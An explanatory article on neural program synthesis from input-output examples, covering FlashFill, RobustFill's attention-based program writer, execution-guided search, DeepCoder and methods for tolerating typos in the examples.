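# Neural program synthesis as a sequence of operations: RobustFill, execution-guided search and ExeDec

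## Program search as a path from input to output

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. In programming by example, the description is a handful of inputs, each paired with the output the user wants, and the synthesizer has to find a program that turns every input into its output. Researchers have trained neural networks for this task since about 2016. Some, such as RobustFill, write the whole program after reading the examples. Others build it one operation at a time. An interpreter runs the unfinished program, and the network uses the resulting values to predict the next operation. A later system, ExeDec, first predicts the values that the next operation should produce and then writes code to produce them. In every case the program is a path of small steps from input to output, and finding it is difficult because there are so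 many possible paths.

### FlashFill

Programming by example reached a mass audience through Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that research papers spell FlashFill. If a column holds Social Security numbers without hyphens, such as 123456789, the user can type 123-45-6789 in the next column, and Excel fills in the remaining rows in the same format. Gantenbein, in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, traces the feature to a flight in December 2009, when a passenger asked Sumit Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher, how to merge columns of first and last names and he did not know. Flash Fill shipped with Excel 2013, and Microsoft still enables it by default in Excel for Windows. It leaves plain text in the cells, whereas Formula by Example, which Solodkin (2023) describes in *More on Formula by Example* as the next generation of the technology, leaves a formula that the user can edit and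 reuse.

The method behind the product comes from Gulwani (2011), *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*. Gulwani had studied Excel help forums and found that people with a text-formatting problem mostly explained it by giving examples. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from messy rows. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, which worked until the user tried a row without a bracket. The second found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right. It failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY, though each program had worked on every example the expert had seen when writing it. The third program, which searched for the pattern ???-???-????, satisfied the user.

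### Consistent programs and correct ones

A synthesizer of this kind searches for programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task, rather than in a general language such as Python. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues, 2018) explains that the language has to suit the tasks of its domain and still be small enough to search. Gulwani's string language can copy a substring, insert fixed text, join pieces together, and repeat or branch in limited ways. Its text patterns cannot express "this or that", which helps the algorithm quickly list the patterns that fit a given stretch of text. An operation, such as extracting the second word or sorting a list, is one step of a program in such a language, together with its arguments.

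The examples are pairs (I₁, O₁), …, (Iₙ, Oₙ), and a program P is consistent if P(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for every i. The synthesizer can check this by running P, but only on the examples it has. Vijayakumar and colleagues describe a user who wants "Yann LeCunn" shortened to "Y LeCunn", "Hugo Larochelle" to "H Larochelle" and "Tara Sainath" to "T Sainath". One consistent program takes the first letter of the first word and adds the second word. Another takes the fourth letter from the end of the first word, which gives the same result when the first name has four letters. Given "Yoshua Bengio", the first program returns "Y Bengio" and the second returns "s Bengio". With one to three examples, a language like FlashFill's may contain up to 10²⁰ consistent programs.

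Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, measure generalization accuracy, the share of tasks for which the program found is also right on held-out examples. They typically show the system four examples and hold back six, and count a task as solved only if all six held-out outputs are exactly right. Zohar and Wolf (2018), in *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector*, work with lists of integers and count any program consistent with the given examples as a success. They argue that string tasks need a further test because simple insertions, deletions and replacements can turn any string into any other, while finding any consistent program in their list language is already hard. Interpreting a success rate in this literature therefore requires knowing which measure it uses.

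### A list, two operations and a wrong turn

*ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the list language from DeepCoder, an earlier system, with a small task. The input is [5, 3, -4] and the desired output is [9, 16, 25]. The program squares every element and sorts the result. Each line applies one operation and stores the result in a new variable.

| Line of the program | New value | Variables now available |
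|---|---|---|
| `x0 = INPUT` | [5, 3, -4] | x0 |
| `x1 = Map (**2) x0` | [25, 9, 16] | x0, x1 |
| `x2 = Sort x1` | [9, 16, 25] | x0, x1, x2 |

`Map` applies a function to each element, in this case squaring it. The first two lines form a partial program, to which the synthesizer still has to add operations. The partial program's execution state consists of the values it has produced so far, here x0 = [5, 3, -4] and x1 = [25, 9, 16]. These values don't indicate that the next operation should be a sort, so the network also needs the desired output to choose the next line.

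Now suppose the synthesizer sorts first, as it might because the desired output is in ascending order. That gives [-4, 3, 5], and squaring gives [16, 9, 25], with 16 and 9 in the wrong order. The program can still reach the output by sorting again, or by going back to x0, squaring it and sorting the result. Either way it needs three operations instead of two, so it fails under a limit of two. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* that in this language an unnecessary step like this goes undetected when it happens. The new value is added to the existing ones and the target stays the same, but the step counts against the limit and its result becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

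A single pair of lists can also fit more than one program. A program that squares, keeps only the values above zero and then sorts also turns [5, 3, -4] into [9, 16, 25]. A second example, [0, 1, 2] with the output [0, 1, 4], rules this program out, because it drops the zero and returns [1, 4]. The second example isn't enough by itself, because squaring alone produces the same output.

| Operations so far | From [5, 3, -4], target [9, 16, 25] | From [0, 1, 2], target [0, 1, 4] |
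|---|---|---|
| square | [25, 9, 16] | [0, 1, 4] |
| square, sort | [9, 16, 25] | [0, 1, 4] |
| sort | [-4, 3, 5] | [0, 1, 2] |
| sort, square | [16, 9, 25] | [0, 1, 4] |

Every operation has to run on all the examples together, and the search ends only when the same program takes every example to its target. If the search handled the two lists separately, it could stop after one operation on the second and continue with the first. That would produce a different program for each list, with no way to decide which one to run on a new list. Zohar and Wolf call the values and the desired output for one example a state, and the combined states of all the examples an environment. Their network takes the whole environment as input and predicts one next statement for all the examples.

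### Synthesis as a Markov decision process

*Write, Execute, Assess* (Ellis, Nye and colleagues, 2019) describes this step-by-step construction as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning for a series of choices in which each result depends only on the current state and the choice made.

A state in their process is a pair (pp, spec). Here pp is the set of partial programs built so far and spec is the specification, which in programming by example means the input-output pairs. At the start pp is empty. An action a is one rule of the language's grammar, comparable to a line of code typed at a prompt. The transition applies the rule to pp in one of two ways. A rule that needs no earlier piece adds a new small program, so that pp becomes pp ∪ {a}. A rule that takes earlier pieces t₁, …, tₖ as arguments joins them into a larger program and removes the pieces:

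(pp ∪ {a(t₁, …, tₖ)}) − {t₁, …, tₖ}

The reward is 1 if some program in pp meets the specification and 0 otherwise.

On the list task, pp goes from the empty set to {x0}, then to {Map (**2) x0}, and then to {Sort (Map (**2) x0)}, which gives the reward of 1. The input x0 leaves the set once it is used as the argument to the squaring step, whereas old variables stay available in the DeepCoder language. Using x0 again would require adding it to the set again.

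This reward gives no credit for being close. Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung (2018), in *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search*, had already used a Markov decision process for short assembly-language programs, with a line of code as the action and a graded reward. Their reward rises as the program's current values approach the target values, measured by average relative error, and falls with program length. They acknowledge a key assumption, that the reward contains some gradient towards the right program. The list task shows how this assumption can fail. If their error measure is applied element by element, the untouched input [5, 3, -4] has an error of 0.81 and the correctly squared list [25, 9, 16] has an error of 0.86, so the right first step slightly lowers the reward. A reward of 1 or 0 avoids this problem but offers no guidance before the end.

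### Program text or computed values

One way to describe the state to a model is to give it the text of the partial program. Chen, Wang and colleagues do this in Concord, the system presented in *Program Synthesis using Deduction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Each state is a program with holes, and each action uses a grammar rule to fill one. The reward is 1 for a complete program that meets the specification, -1 for a program that is wrong or cannot lead to a solution, and 0 otherwise. In this style, the list program starts as `Sort(?)`, becomes `Sort(Map(**2, ?))`, and ends as `Sort(Map(**2, x0))`. The last operation to run appears first, and an ordinary interpreter has nothing to run until `x0` fills the last hole.

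A synthesizer can still reason about a program with holes. One of Concord's examples is the partial program `add(reverse(x), take(x, N))`, where `add` sums two lists of equal length pair by pair and `take` keeps the first N elements. Reversing a list preserves its length and `take` shortens it, so no choice of N can make the lengths match, and Concord can discard the program without completing it. The same argument rules out the version with `drop` in place of `take`, which the search may not have visited yet.

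Ellis and colleagues instead run the programs in each state through an interpreter and give the network only the resulting values, along with the specification. They do this because a tiny change in a program's text can change its behaviour enormously. In the list task, `Map (**2)` and `Map (*2)` differ by one character but produce [25, 9, 16] and [10, 6, -8]. Programs that look different can also produce the same result. `ZipWith (*) x0 x0`, which multiplies x0 by itself element by element, gives the same list as `Map (**2)`. A network that reads program text has to learn these effects for every operation, whereas an interpreter computes them directly.

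A drawback of computed values is that they hide any difference between programs that does not show up in the given examples. In the task with the shortened names, the first letter and the fourth letter from the end are both "Y", "H" and "T". A model given only those letters cannot distinguish the program that will work for Yoshua from the one that won't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give their network both the current values and the lines that produced them, which preserves the difference between the programs. Execution also requires a language in which every partial program can run, and a program with an unfinished loop or branch may not.

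### How many programs there are

A program in RobustFill's language for strings is a series of expressions whose results the program joins end to end. Devlin and colleagues put the number of different expressions at about 30 million. Two of them in a row make 9 × 10¹⁴ programs, and three make

(3 × 10⁷)³ = 2.7 × 10²²

A computer that tested a million programs every second would need more than 850 million years to get through them.

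The search can avoid most of that work by comparing each piece with the output as soon as the piece is complete. In the example of "Yann LeCunn" and "Y LeCunn", the pieces appear in the output in order, so the first one has to produce the beginning of it, such as "Y", "Y" and the space, or "Y L". An expression that returns "Yann" fails, which rules out all 9 × 10¹⁴ ways of adding two more expressions. The output has eight characters, so a partial program that has not finished it can have reached only eight places, counting the start. Partial programs that have reached the same place have the same remaining task, so the search needs to solve it only once. Trying every expression at every place takes at most 8 × 30 million, or 240 million, runs for this example.

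That still leaves up to 30 million candidates at each place, because the comparison works only on a finished expression. RobustFill's `GetSpan`, which extracts the text between two pattern matches, takes six arguments and produces nothing to compare until it has all six. A search without information about how the operations work in reverse has to complete the expressions and run them. Devlin and colleagues conclude that even an efficient search of this kind would have to try many millions of candidates.

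Engineers can write the reverse rules by hand, as in PROSE, the Microsoft framework on which Vijayakumar and colleagues build. If the program must turn "Yann" into "Y.L" by joining two parts, the rule for joining gives "Y" or "Y." as the possible outputs of the first part and whatever is left as the output of the second. Each operation needs its own rule, and for some operations many inputs give the same output. Six different lists of three numbers become [9, 16, 25] when sorted, and each of those can come from squaring eight lists that differ only in their signs, so reversing just these two operations gives 48 possible inputs.

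Lists also lack the check on the beginning of the output. [25, 9, 16] and [9, 16, 25] differ in every position, yet a single sorting operation turns the first into the second. Millions of choices per step also occur outside string programs. In the programs for drawing three-dimensional shapes that Ellis and colleagues study, each line of code has about 1.3 million possibilities. Neural systems use trained models to choose the few worth running.

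### Policy, value function and beam search

A policy is a model that gives a probability to each possible next operation in the current state. Ellis and colleagues write it as π(a | values, spec), the probability of action a given the computed values and the specification. At the start of the list task, a policy might give 0.5 to sorting, because the output is in order, and 0.3 to squaring, because 9, 16 and 25 are all squares (these probabilities are invented). The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

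A value function is a model that estimates how likely a partial program is to lead to a solution. If the reward is 1 for a program that meets the specification and 0 otherwise, the expected reward from a state is the probability that the policy will go on to reach such a program. The estimate therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, the state [25, 9, 16] is one sort away from the target, but its value is low under a policy that almost never proposes sorting at that point.

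At each step, beam search extends every partial program it has kept, then keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring results. If the score is the policy's probability, a beam of one keeps the sorted list, at 0.5, and discards the squared list. A beam of two keeps both, and sorting the squared list then finishes the task. The score can also include the value function. In one variant that Ellis and colleagues test, the search adds the logarithm of the value to the logarithm of the policy's probability, which is equivalent to multiplying the two. Suppose the value function gives 0.9 to the squared list and 0.4 to the sorted one. The scores become 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so even a beam of one keeps the squared list.

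## RobustFill: writing the whole program from the examples

RobustFill's policy is a network that chooses the next program token, and in the basic version an interpreter runs only finished programs. Devlin and colleagues modeled it on machine translation, with the examples as the source text and the program as the translation. While writing, the network has only the example strings, the tokens it has already written and its internal state, with no direct access to the values the partial program would produce.

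### The string language

In RobustFill's language, `Concat` joins the results of a program's expressions, and there are no branches or loops. Each expression is of one of these kinds:

- A constant expression, `ConstStr`, adds one fixed character, such as a comma.
- A substring expression copies part of the input. `SubStr` takes the text between two numbered positions, and `GetSpan` takes the text between two pattern matches.
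- A nesting expression applies a function to the input, to a substring, or to the result of another such function. `GetToken` picks out, say, the second number or the last word, `ToCase` changes capital letters, and `Replace` swaps one punctuation mark or space for another.

To turn January into "jan", for instance, `ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1, 3))` takes the first three letters and puts them in lower case. `GetSpan` needs six arguments, three for each end of the text it copies: a pattern, which match of that pattern to use, and whether to cut at the start or the end of the match. One of the test tasks adds missing brackets to medical codes such as "[CPT-101". RobustFill's program uses `GetSpan('[', 1, Start, Number, 1, End)` to copy everything from the first opening bracket to the end of the first number, then adds the constant "]". It also works on codes that already have the closing bracket,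 since it never copies the old one.

A longer program from Devlin and colleagues rewrites names with the surname first. Its four expressions run as follows on the input "DOUG Q. Macklin".

| Expression | Result | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| `GetToken(Alpha, -1)` | "Macklin" | "Macklin" |
| `ConstStr(',')` | "," | "Macklin," |
| `ConstStr(' ')` | " " | "Macklin, " |
| `ToCase(Proper, GetToken(Alpha, 1))` | "Doug" | "Macklin, Doug" |

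`Alpha` means a run of letters, and -1 means the last such run. The program therefore ignores the middle initial and the number in "Steve P. Green (9)" and outputs "Green, Steve".

The network writes such a program with a vocabulary of 430 tokens. A nesting function and its settings form a single token, because there are few combinations. `GetSpan` has far too many combinations for that, so the network writes its name and then its arguments one by one. Instead of choosing once among 30 million expressions, the network makes a few choices among 430 tokens, and it can use the examples for each choice.

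### How the network reads the examples

RobustFill uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time, updating a vector called the hidden state at each one. One LSTM reads the characters of the example's input string, another reads those of its output string, and a third writes the program.

In the simplest version, each LSTM passes only its final hidden state to the next, so a single vector of 512 numbers has to encode everything about both strings. The better versions use an attention layer, which compares the current hidden state with the vector stored for each character, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the stored vectors. This lets the network draw on a particular stretch of text at any step.

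Devlin and colleagues tested three versions with attention. In Attention-A, the program writer attends to the output string only, although the LSTM that reads the output attends to the input. Attention-B lets the writer attend to both strings, which they call double attention. Attention-C adds encoders that read each string in both directions. At step i, double attention computes

sᵢᴬ = Attention(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Sᴬ)

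sᵢᴮ = Attention(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, sᵢᴬ, Sᴮ)

hᵢ = LSTM(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, sᵢᴬ, sᵢᴮ)

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the writer's previous hidden state and xᵢ is its current input, the token it has just written. Sᴬ holds the vectors for the characters of the output string and Sᴮ holds those for the input string. The second line uses sᵢᴬ, the result of attending to the output, so what the network attends to in the output can affect where it attends in the input. After writing the comma and the space in the example above, it could attend to "Doug" in the output and then to the text in the input that "Doug" came from.

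All this handles one example, and one example rarely settles the program. RobustFill therefore runs a copy of the three LSTMs for every example, all with the same weights, and combines them just before choosing each token. If hⱼᵢ is the hidden state of the writer for example j at step i, then

mᵢ = MaxPoolⱼ(tanh(W hⱼᵢ))

yᵢ = Softmax(V mᵢ)

W and V are matrices of learned weights. Max-pooling keeps the largest value at each position of the vectors. If two examples gave the short vectors (0.9, -0.2) and (0.1, 0.6), the pooled vector would be (0.9, 0.6). The softmax converts the pooled vector into a probability for each of the 430 tokens. All the copies continue with the same token, so the examples together produce one program. Max-pooling works for any number of examples, and their order doesn't affect the result.

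Devlin and colleagues call this late pooling. Combining the examples into one summary vector before decoding starts would leave the decoder no separate strings to attend to.

### Training on random programs

Only a few hundred real spreadsheet tasks were available, too few to train on, so Devlin and colleagues generated their training data. They sampled random programs of up to ten expressions and worked out what an input must contain for each program to run. For instance, a program that extracts the fourth number needs an input with at least four numbers. They filled in the rest of the input with random characters and ran the program to get the output. They discarded samples whose output was empty or longer than 100 characters.

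The resulting examples look like gibberish rather than spreadsheet data. One training program concatenates the third alphanumeric token, everything after the colon, and the first four characters of its input, turning "zLny xmHg 8:43 A44q" into "843 A44qzLny". The argument for training on such strings is that the network has to learn what each function does, and `GetToken` works the same way on gibberish as on names.

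In training, the network adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the program that generated the examples:

log P(program | examples) = Σᵢ log yᵢ(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the program's i-th token. Another program that does the same job earns no credit, one of several problems with generated data that later training methods address. The network saw 256 million random programs with four examples each, about a billion examples in all, which took roughly 24 hours on two graphics cards.

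### Running the candidates, finished and unfinished

After training, beam search produces the k most probable programs, and an interpreter runs each one on the examples. RobustFill returns the most probable program that is consistent with the examples. Devlin and colleagues tried other rules for choosing among the consistent programs, such as taking the shortest, and none did better.

RobustFill relies heavily on this check. When the network generates only one program per task (a beam of one), that program is consistent with the examples shown only about half the time. Devlin and colleagues conclude that the network's grasp of what the functions do is "still far from perfect".

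RobustFill's second search method, DP-Beam, does part of the checking while the network is still writing the program. Whenever the network finishes an expression, the interpreter runs the partial program on every example, and the search drops it unless each desired output begins with the text produced so far. In the surname task, a program that starts with the last seven characters gets "Macklin" right but fails on "Laura Jane Jones", where it produces "e Jones" and the output should begin with "Jones". Dropping it leaves room in the beam for programs that can still succeed.

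DP-Beam is thus an early, limited form of execution guidance. The search uses the interpreter's result only to decide whether to keep a partial program. The network never receives that result, so it still has to infer from the tokens how much of the output the program has covered.

### Results on real spreadsheet tasks

The test set, FlashFillTest, contains 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets, with the usual four examples shown and six held out.

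*Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016) described the strongest earlier neural system on these tasks. Its network builds the program as a tree. At every step it passes information from the leaves of the unfinished tree up to the root and back down, so that each leaf has a vector that reflects the whole tree. It then scores every way of expanding every open leaf by taking the inner product of the leaf's vector with a vector for the grammar rule, and converts the scores into probabilities. On random programs of up to 13 instructions that it had not seen in training, the network found a program that fitted the examples in 94% of cases with 100 samples.

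Real tasks were harder. The tree network solved 91 of 238 (38%), even with 2,000 samples or more per task. Some failures were close, such as a program that left out the closing bracket when the target output was "(617) 444-5454". The network couldn't solve tasks with four or more `Concat` operations, which Parisotto and colleagues attributed mainly to the difficulty of training on larger programs. It also did worse with more examples, solving about 29% of tasks when trained with ten examples per task, against 38% with five. RobustFill's accuracy rises with the number of examples.

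| Share of tasks solved | Beam 100 | Beam 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parisotto and colleagues | 23% | 34% |
| RobustFill without attention | 51% | 56% |
| RobustFill, Attention-C | 83% | 86% |
| RobustFill, Attention-C with DP-Beam | 89% | 92% |

The comparison within RobustFill is more informative. With the same language and a beam of 100, adding attention raises accuracy from 51% to 83%. DP-Beam reaches 89% with a beam of 100, taking about 0.3 seconds per task, while plain beam search reaches 86% with a beam of 1,000.

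The gap between 34% and 92% is harder to explain. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because RobustFill beats the earlier system by a wide margin even without it. Part of the gap comes from the language. About 20% of the test tasks need `GetSpan`, which the earlier language lacked, although adding it also made the space of programs ten times larger. The test conditions may differ too. Parisotto and colleagues report 23% and 34% on their own set of 238 tasks with five examples each, while Devlin and colleagues list the same figures beside results on 205 tasks with four examples each. The earlier paper also describes success as giving the right outputs on the example set and doesn't mention held-out examples. If its figures for real tasks follow that rule, they overstate how well the older system would do on held-out examples.

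The two papers also differ on whether a network should build programs as trees. Parisotto and colleagues tried a plain LSTM that wrote the program as a sequence, and it scored 42% on random programs, compared with 91% for the tree network. The LSTM had to write out all the brackets of the tree, which meant around 100 symbols for a program that the tree network could build in 13 steps. RobustFill's programs are mostly flat lists with few brackets, and in preliminary experiments Devlin and colleagues found too little benefit from a tree structure to make it worth using.

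Vijayakumar and colleagues in Microsoft's PROSE group reported less favourable results for RobustFill. They trained their own version, with Attention-C and DP-Beam, and tested it on 73 customer tasks with fewer examples.

| Examples shown | RobustFill, beam 100 | RobustFill, beam 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 34.1% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 63.4% |

PROSE, with its hand-written reverse rules, solved 67.1% of these tasks from a single example. On tasks that took PROSE at least half a second, RobustFill took about four times as long with a beam of 100 and about 25 times as long with a beam of 1,000. Vijayakumar and colleagues blame RobustFill's worse results on random training programs, which teach the network to write programs no one would want, and on the need to generate many candidates and filter them afterwards.

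These numbers come from proponents of a rival system who used a different test set, so they don't contradict the 92%. They do show how much that result depends on having four examples. Many programs fit a single example. PROSE chooses among them with a ranking function that engineers tuned to prefer general programs, for instance by penalizing overly specific patterns. RobustFill chooses using only the probabilities it learned from random programs.

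### Consistent programs that fail

RobustFill can still produce the wrong program when given four examples. Devlin and colleagues show several failures, and in most of them the program is right on all four examples but wrong on a later row.

| New input | RobustFill's output | Desired output |
|---|---|---|
| +386 1 5800 839 | 38.1.5800.839 | 386.1.5800.839 |
| +1 617 225 2121 | 16.617.225.2121 | 1.617.225.2121 |
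| 10 Apple 2 Oranges 13 Bananas 40 Pears | 1.P. | A.P. |
| 223 1stAvenue | 223-1stAvenue | 223-1st-Avenue |

In the telephone task, the four examples had the country codes 32, 44, 90 and 44. The program takes the first two digits, which is the whole code in every example but not for Slovenia (386) or the United States (1). Taking the first number would have worked in every case. The Apple row comes from a task to extract the initials of the first and last items in a list. All four examples began with a letter, so the program takes the first character of the text, which here is a digit. In the last row, the program replaces spaces with hyphens, but the address is missing a space.

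A fifth example with a three-digit country code would have exposed the telephone error. A model that better predicted which programs people tend to want might avoid the error without that example.

One failure had a different cause. The task was to turn entries such as "28;#DSI;#139;#ApplicationVirtualization;#148;#BPOS;#138;#Microsoft PowerPoint" into a list of the names separated by hyphens. None of the 100 most probable programs was consistent with the examples, and the closest produced only "DSI-Application". A fifth example would not have helped, because the search never reached a program that fit the first four.

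### Predicting the outputs without a program

A spreadsheet user wants the column filled in and may never look at the program. A network could therefore skip the program and write each missing output directly, character by character. Devlin and colleagues call this approach program induction, and they built a network for it from nearly the same parts as RobustFill. The network reads the four examples and one new input, attends to both, and writes the new output. They trained it on the same random data as RobustFill, though in principle it could learn from real examples alone, without a programming language.

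The direct network solved 53% of the tasks, while a comparable version of RobustFill (Attention-A, beam 100) solved 81%. The difference comes largely from checking candidates. With a beam of one, RobustFill does about as well as the direct network. A larger beam helps RobustFill because the interpreter can reject wrong programs. The direct network used a beam of three, and a larger beam didn't help, because it can't check its candidates when the correct output for the new row is unknown.

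RobustFill's lead over the direct network also depends on how results are scored. A program tends to get all six held-out outputs right or none, and fewer than 10% of RobustFill's results were partly right. The direct network treats each row separately, and on 33% of the tasks it got some rows right and others wrong. If every correct row earns credit, the lead shrinks from 28 percentage points to about 10.

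The better measure depends on the use. Devlin and colleagues suggest that someone who fills a whole column at once needs every row to be right, while occasional errors could be acceptable in a tool that offers suggestions cell by cell. A program is also better for filling a whole column because its mistakes follow a rule, whereas the direct network's mistakes may have no pattern. Someone who notices that a program returned "38" in place of "386" can look for the same error in the other three-digit codes.

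### Typos in the examples

People make mistakes when they type examples. In Devlin and colleagues' version of the surname task, the output for "john Smith" is "Smith, Jhn" and the output for "Frank Lee (123)" is "LEe, Frank". The right program is therefore inconsistent with two of the four examples. A synthesizer that accepts only programs consistent with every example will reject it and return either nothing or a contorted program that reproduces the typos.

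To handle such cases, Devlin and colleagues added random typos to the training data and had RobustFill pick the candidate program whose outputs are closest to the given ones in character edits, rather than requiring an exact match. The right program's outputs for the surname task are two edits away from the examples, one for the missing "o" and one for the capital "E". They also went back to plain beam search, because DP-Beam would have dropped the right program, since its output "Smith, John" is not a prefix of "Smith, Jhn".

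The researchers then inserted, deleted or changed random characters in the four examples given for each test task and left the held-out examples clean. RobustFill's accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each wrong character. The Flash Fill feature in Excel 2016 matched RobustFill's best result of 92% on tasks without typos, but it barely worked with one or two wrong characters. In the paper's main comparison on noisy examples, RobustFill solved 80% of the tasks and Excel solved 6%.

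Excel's 92% on clean examples probably overstates its accuracy, because its developers built Flash Fill by hand using the same test set, according to a footnote in the paper. On noisy examples, RobustFill, unlike Excel, had trained on the same kind of typo and used a selection rule that tolerated typos by counting edits. The experiment shows that a synthesizer that requires exact string matches cannot cope with typos, but it doesn't show how much of RobustFill's tolerance comes from the neural network and how much from counting edits.

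### Symbolic synthesizers that tolerate errors

Counting edits doesn't require a neural network. Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, search for the program that minimizes a combination of two quantities: a loss, which measures how far the program's outputs are from the given ones, and the program's complexity. One version of the objective is

loss + λ × complexity

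where λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a simpler program. Their system needs no training.

It also relies heavily on execution. The search runs small expressions on all the example inputs, builds larger ones from the results, and groups programs that produce the same values. Programs in a group have the same loss, so the search needs to keep only the simplest one from each group before comparing the groups. This is guaranteed to find the best program under the chosen objective within a set size limit, while beam search over a network's predictions has no such guarantee.

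The result depends on the choice of loss. These are the losses the right program would have on the two misspelled surnames, under four of the measures that Handa and Rinard use.

| Loss | "Smith, Jhn" | "LEe, Frank" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 1 |
| Allows one deleted character only | 1 | infinite |
| Allows changed characters only | infinite | 1 |

The two specialized measures rule out the right program because each allows only one of the two kinds of typo. When the measure fits the errors, though, synthesis can succeed without any correct examples. Handa and Rinard took 16 string tasks with four to seven examples each and deleted one character from every output. With the measure for single deletions, their system found the right program for all 16 tasks. With edit distance, which is less specific to these errors, it found the right program for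 8, and the others needed two or three correct examples. Counting wrong outputs ignores whatever is left of a damaged string, and with that measure every task needed at least one correct example and most needed two or more.

This counters the claim that hand-built synthesizers break down on noisy examples. A symbolic search can tolerate more noise than Devlin and colleagues gave RobustFill if its designer changes the objective. But the best results require knowing in advance which kinds of errors to expect. The experiments also put errors only in the outputs, while RobustFill's test corrupted inputs too. Nobody ran the two systems on the same tasks, so their accuracy can't be compared directly.

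The search is also limited to small programs. Extracting a last name from four clean examples took 0.4 seconds when Handa and Rinard allowed only the shallowest programs and more than seven minutes when they allowed programs four levels deep, although the answer was the same. Their later system Rose, described in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Datasets using Abstraction Refinement Based Optimization* (2021), speeds up the search. It sorts programs into coarse groups and calculates the smallest loss that any program in a group could have. If that loss is already worse than that of the best program found so far, Rose discards the group without checking its programs individually. On one set of noisy tasks, the median speed-up was a factor of 20.5. Of the 286 programs the two systems found, 272 were also right on all the original clean examples.

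A different remedy is to throw out suspicious examples and keep an exact solver. *PLANS* (Dang-Nhu, 2020) does this for programs that describe how an agent behaves in a video. A neural network first translates each video into a list of actions and observations, and a rule-based solver then looks for a program that explains all the lists. In a shooting game, one of the two test environments, the network made at least one error in the 25 videos for more than 99% of the tasks, which would be enough to make the solver fail. PLANS therefore removes the videos about which the network is least confident, one after another, until the solver finds a program. This works with 25 examples and a confidence score for each, but a spreadsheet user may give only four examples, with no scores.

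Sometimes the examples are right but a component of the program makes mistakes. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers programs that use a neural network to recognize objects in pictures. If the network overlooks a baseball bat, the right program for "crop everyone who is holding a bat" gives the wrong output, and a consistency check rejects it. The paper's system, SmartLabel, lets the network return a set of possible answers and rejects a program only if none of them leads to the user's output. Many more programs then remain, so SmartLabel asks the user questions to tell them apart. It found the right program for 98% of 112 tasks, with about five questions on average, while earlier question-asking methods found it for at most 65%.

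Random typos are a mild test of robustness. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, gave a symbolic synthesizer 141 string tasks with three examples each. Like Handa and Rinard's system, it accepts the program with the smallest loss. Random typos made it return a wrong program in only 7 of 705 trials (1%), while wrong outputs chosen to do the most damage did so on 8 of the 141 tasks (5.7%). The dangerous errors look like plausible answers. If "Grace" is replaced with "Hopper", the example supports a program that extracts the surname. The synthesizer ignores "Gracr" because no sensible program produces it.

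The same trick works on current language models. Si and Zhang wrote 20 tasks in which only one example distinguishes the intended program from a rival, and asked the models to predict an output directly. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got all 20 right with clean examples and none right after Si and Zhang changed that example to fit the rival. After the change, the rival program fits every example, so predicting its output is reasonable and doesn't show a weakness of neural networks.

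Si and Zhang show that no method can avoid this entirely. If two programs disagree on at most 2k of the examples, changing k outputs in each program's examples can make the two sets identical. Suppose a synthesizer receives "Ada Lovelace" with the output "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" with the output "Hopper". The user may have wanted first names and made a mistake in the second row, or wanted surnames and made a mistake in the first.

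## Choosing the next operation from the current values

RobustFill's network never receives the values its partial program has computed. Comparing DeepCoder and PCCoder, two systems for lists of integers, gives an idea of how useful such values are. DeepCoder makes one prediction from the examples and then uses a conventional search, while PCCoder runs each new line and makes a new prediction from the results.

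### DeepCoder: one prediction before the search

Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, loosely based their list language on database query languages such as SQL. Ten of its functions work on their own, among them `Sort`, `Reverse`, `Sum` and `Take`. Five others, such as `Map` and `Filter`, need a small function to apply to the elements. The language supplies 19 of these, such as (*4), which multiplies by four, and (<0), which tests for a negative number. One of the paper's programs has four operations:

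```
x0 = INPUT
x1 = Filter (<0) x0
x2 = Map (*4) x1
x3 = Sort x2
x4 = Reverse x3
```

One program keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by four and sorts them from highest to lowest. Its outputs hint at these operations, since every number is negative and divisible by four and the order is descending. DeepCoder's network takes five input-output examples and predicts, for each of 34 functions, the probability that it appears somewhere in the program.

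A symbolic search then uses these probabilities. The search scheme that benefited most from them, "sort and add", first tries programs built from the most probable functions. If none fits the examples, it adds the next most probable function and starts again. Balog and colleagues assume for simplicity that the time to search for a program of length T with C functions is proportional to Cᵀ. For the program above, Cᵀ is 34⁴, or about 1.3 million, with all 34 functions, and 6⁴, or 1,296, with only the six it needs. In tests on three-line programs, the predictions cut the time needed to solve 60% of the tasks from 861 milliseconds to 27.

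The prediction helps less as programs grow, because it doesn't include the order of the functions or their arguments. Even if the network identifies the functions perfectly, a program with four different functions leaves 4⁴ = 256 sequences to try, and one with eight leaves 8⁸, or 16.8 million, before the search has chosen any variables. The prediction also stays the same throughout the search, so it still favors multiplying by four after the program has already done so.

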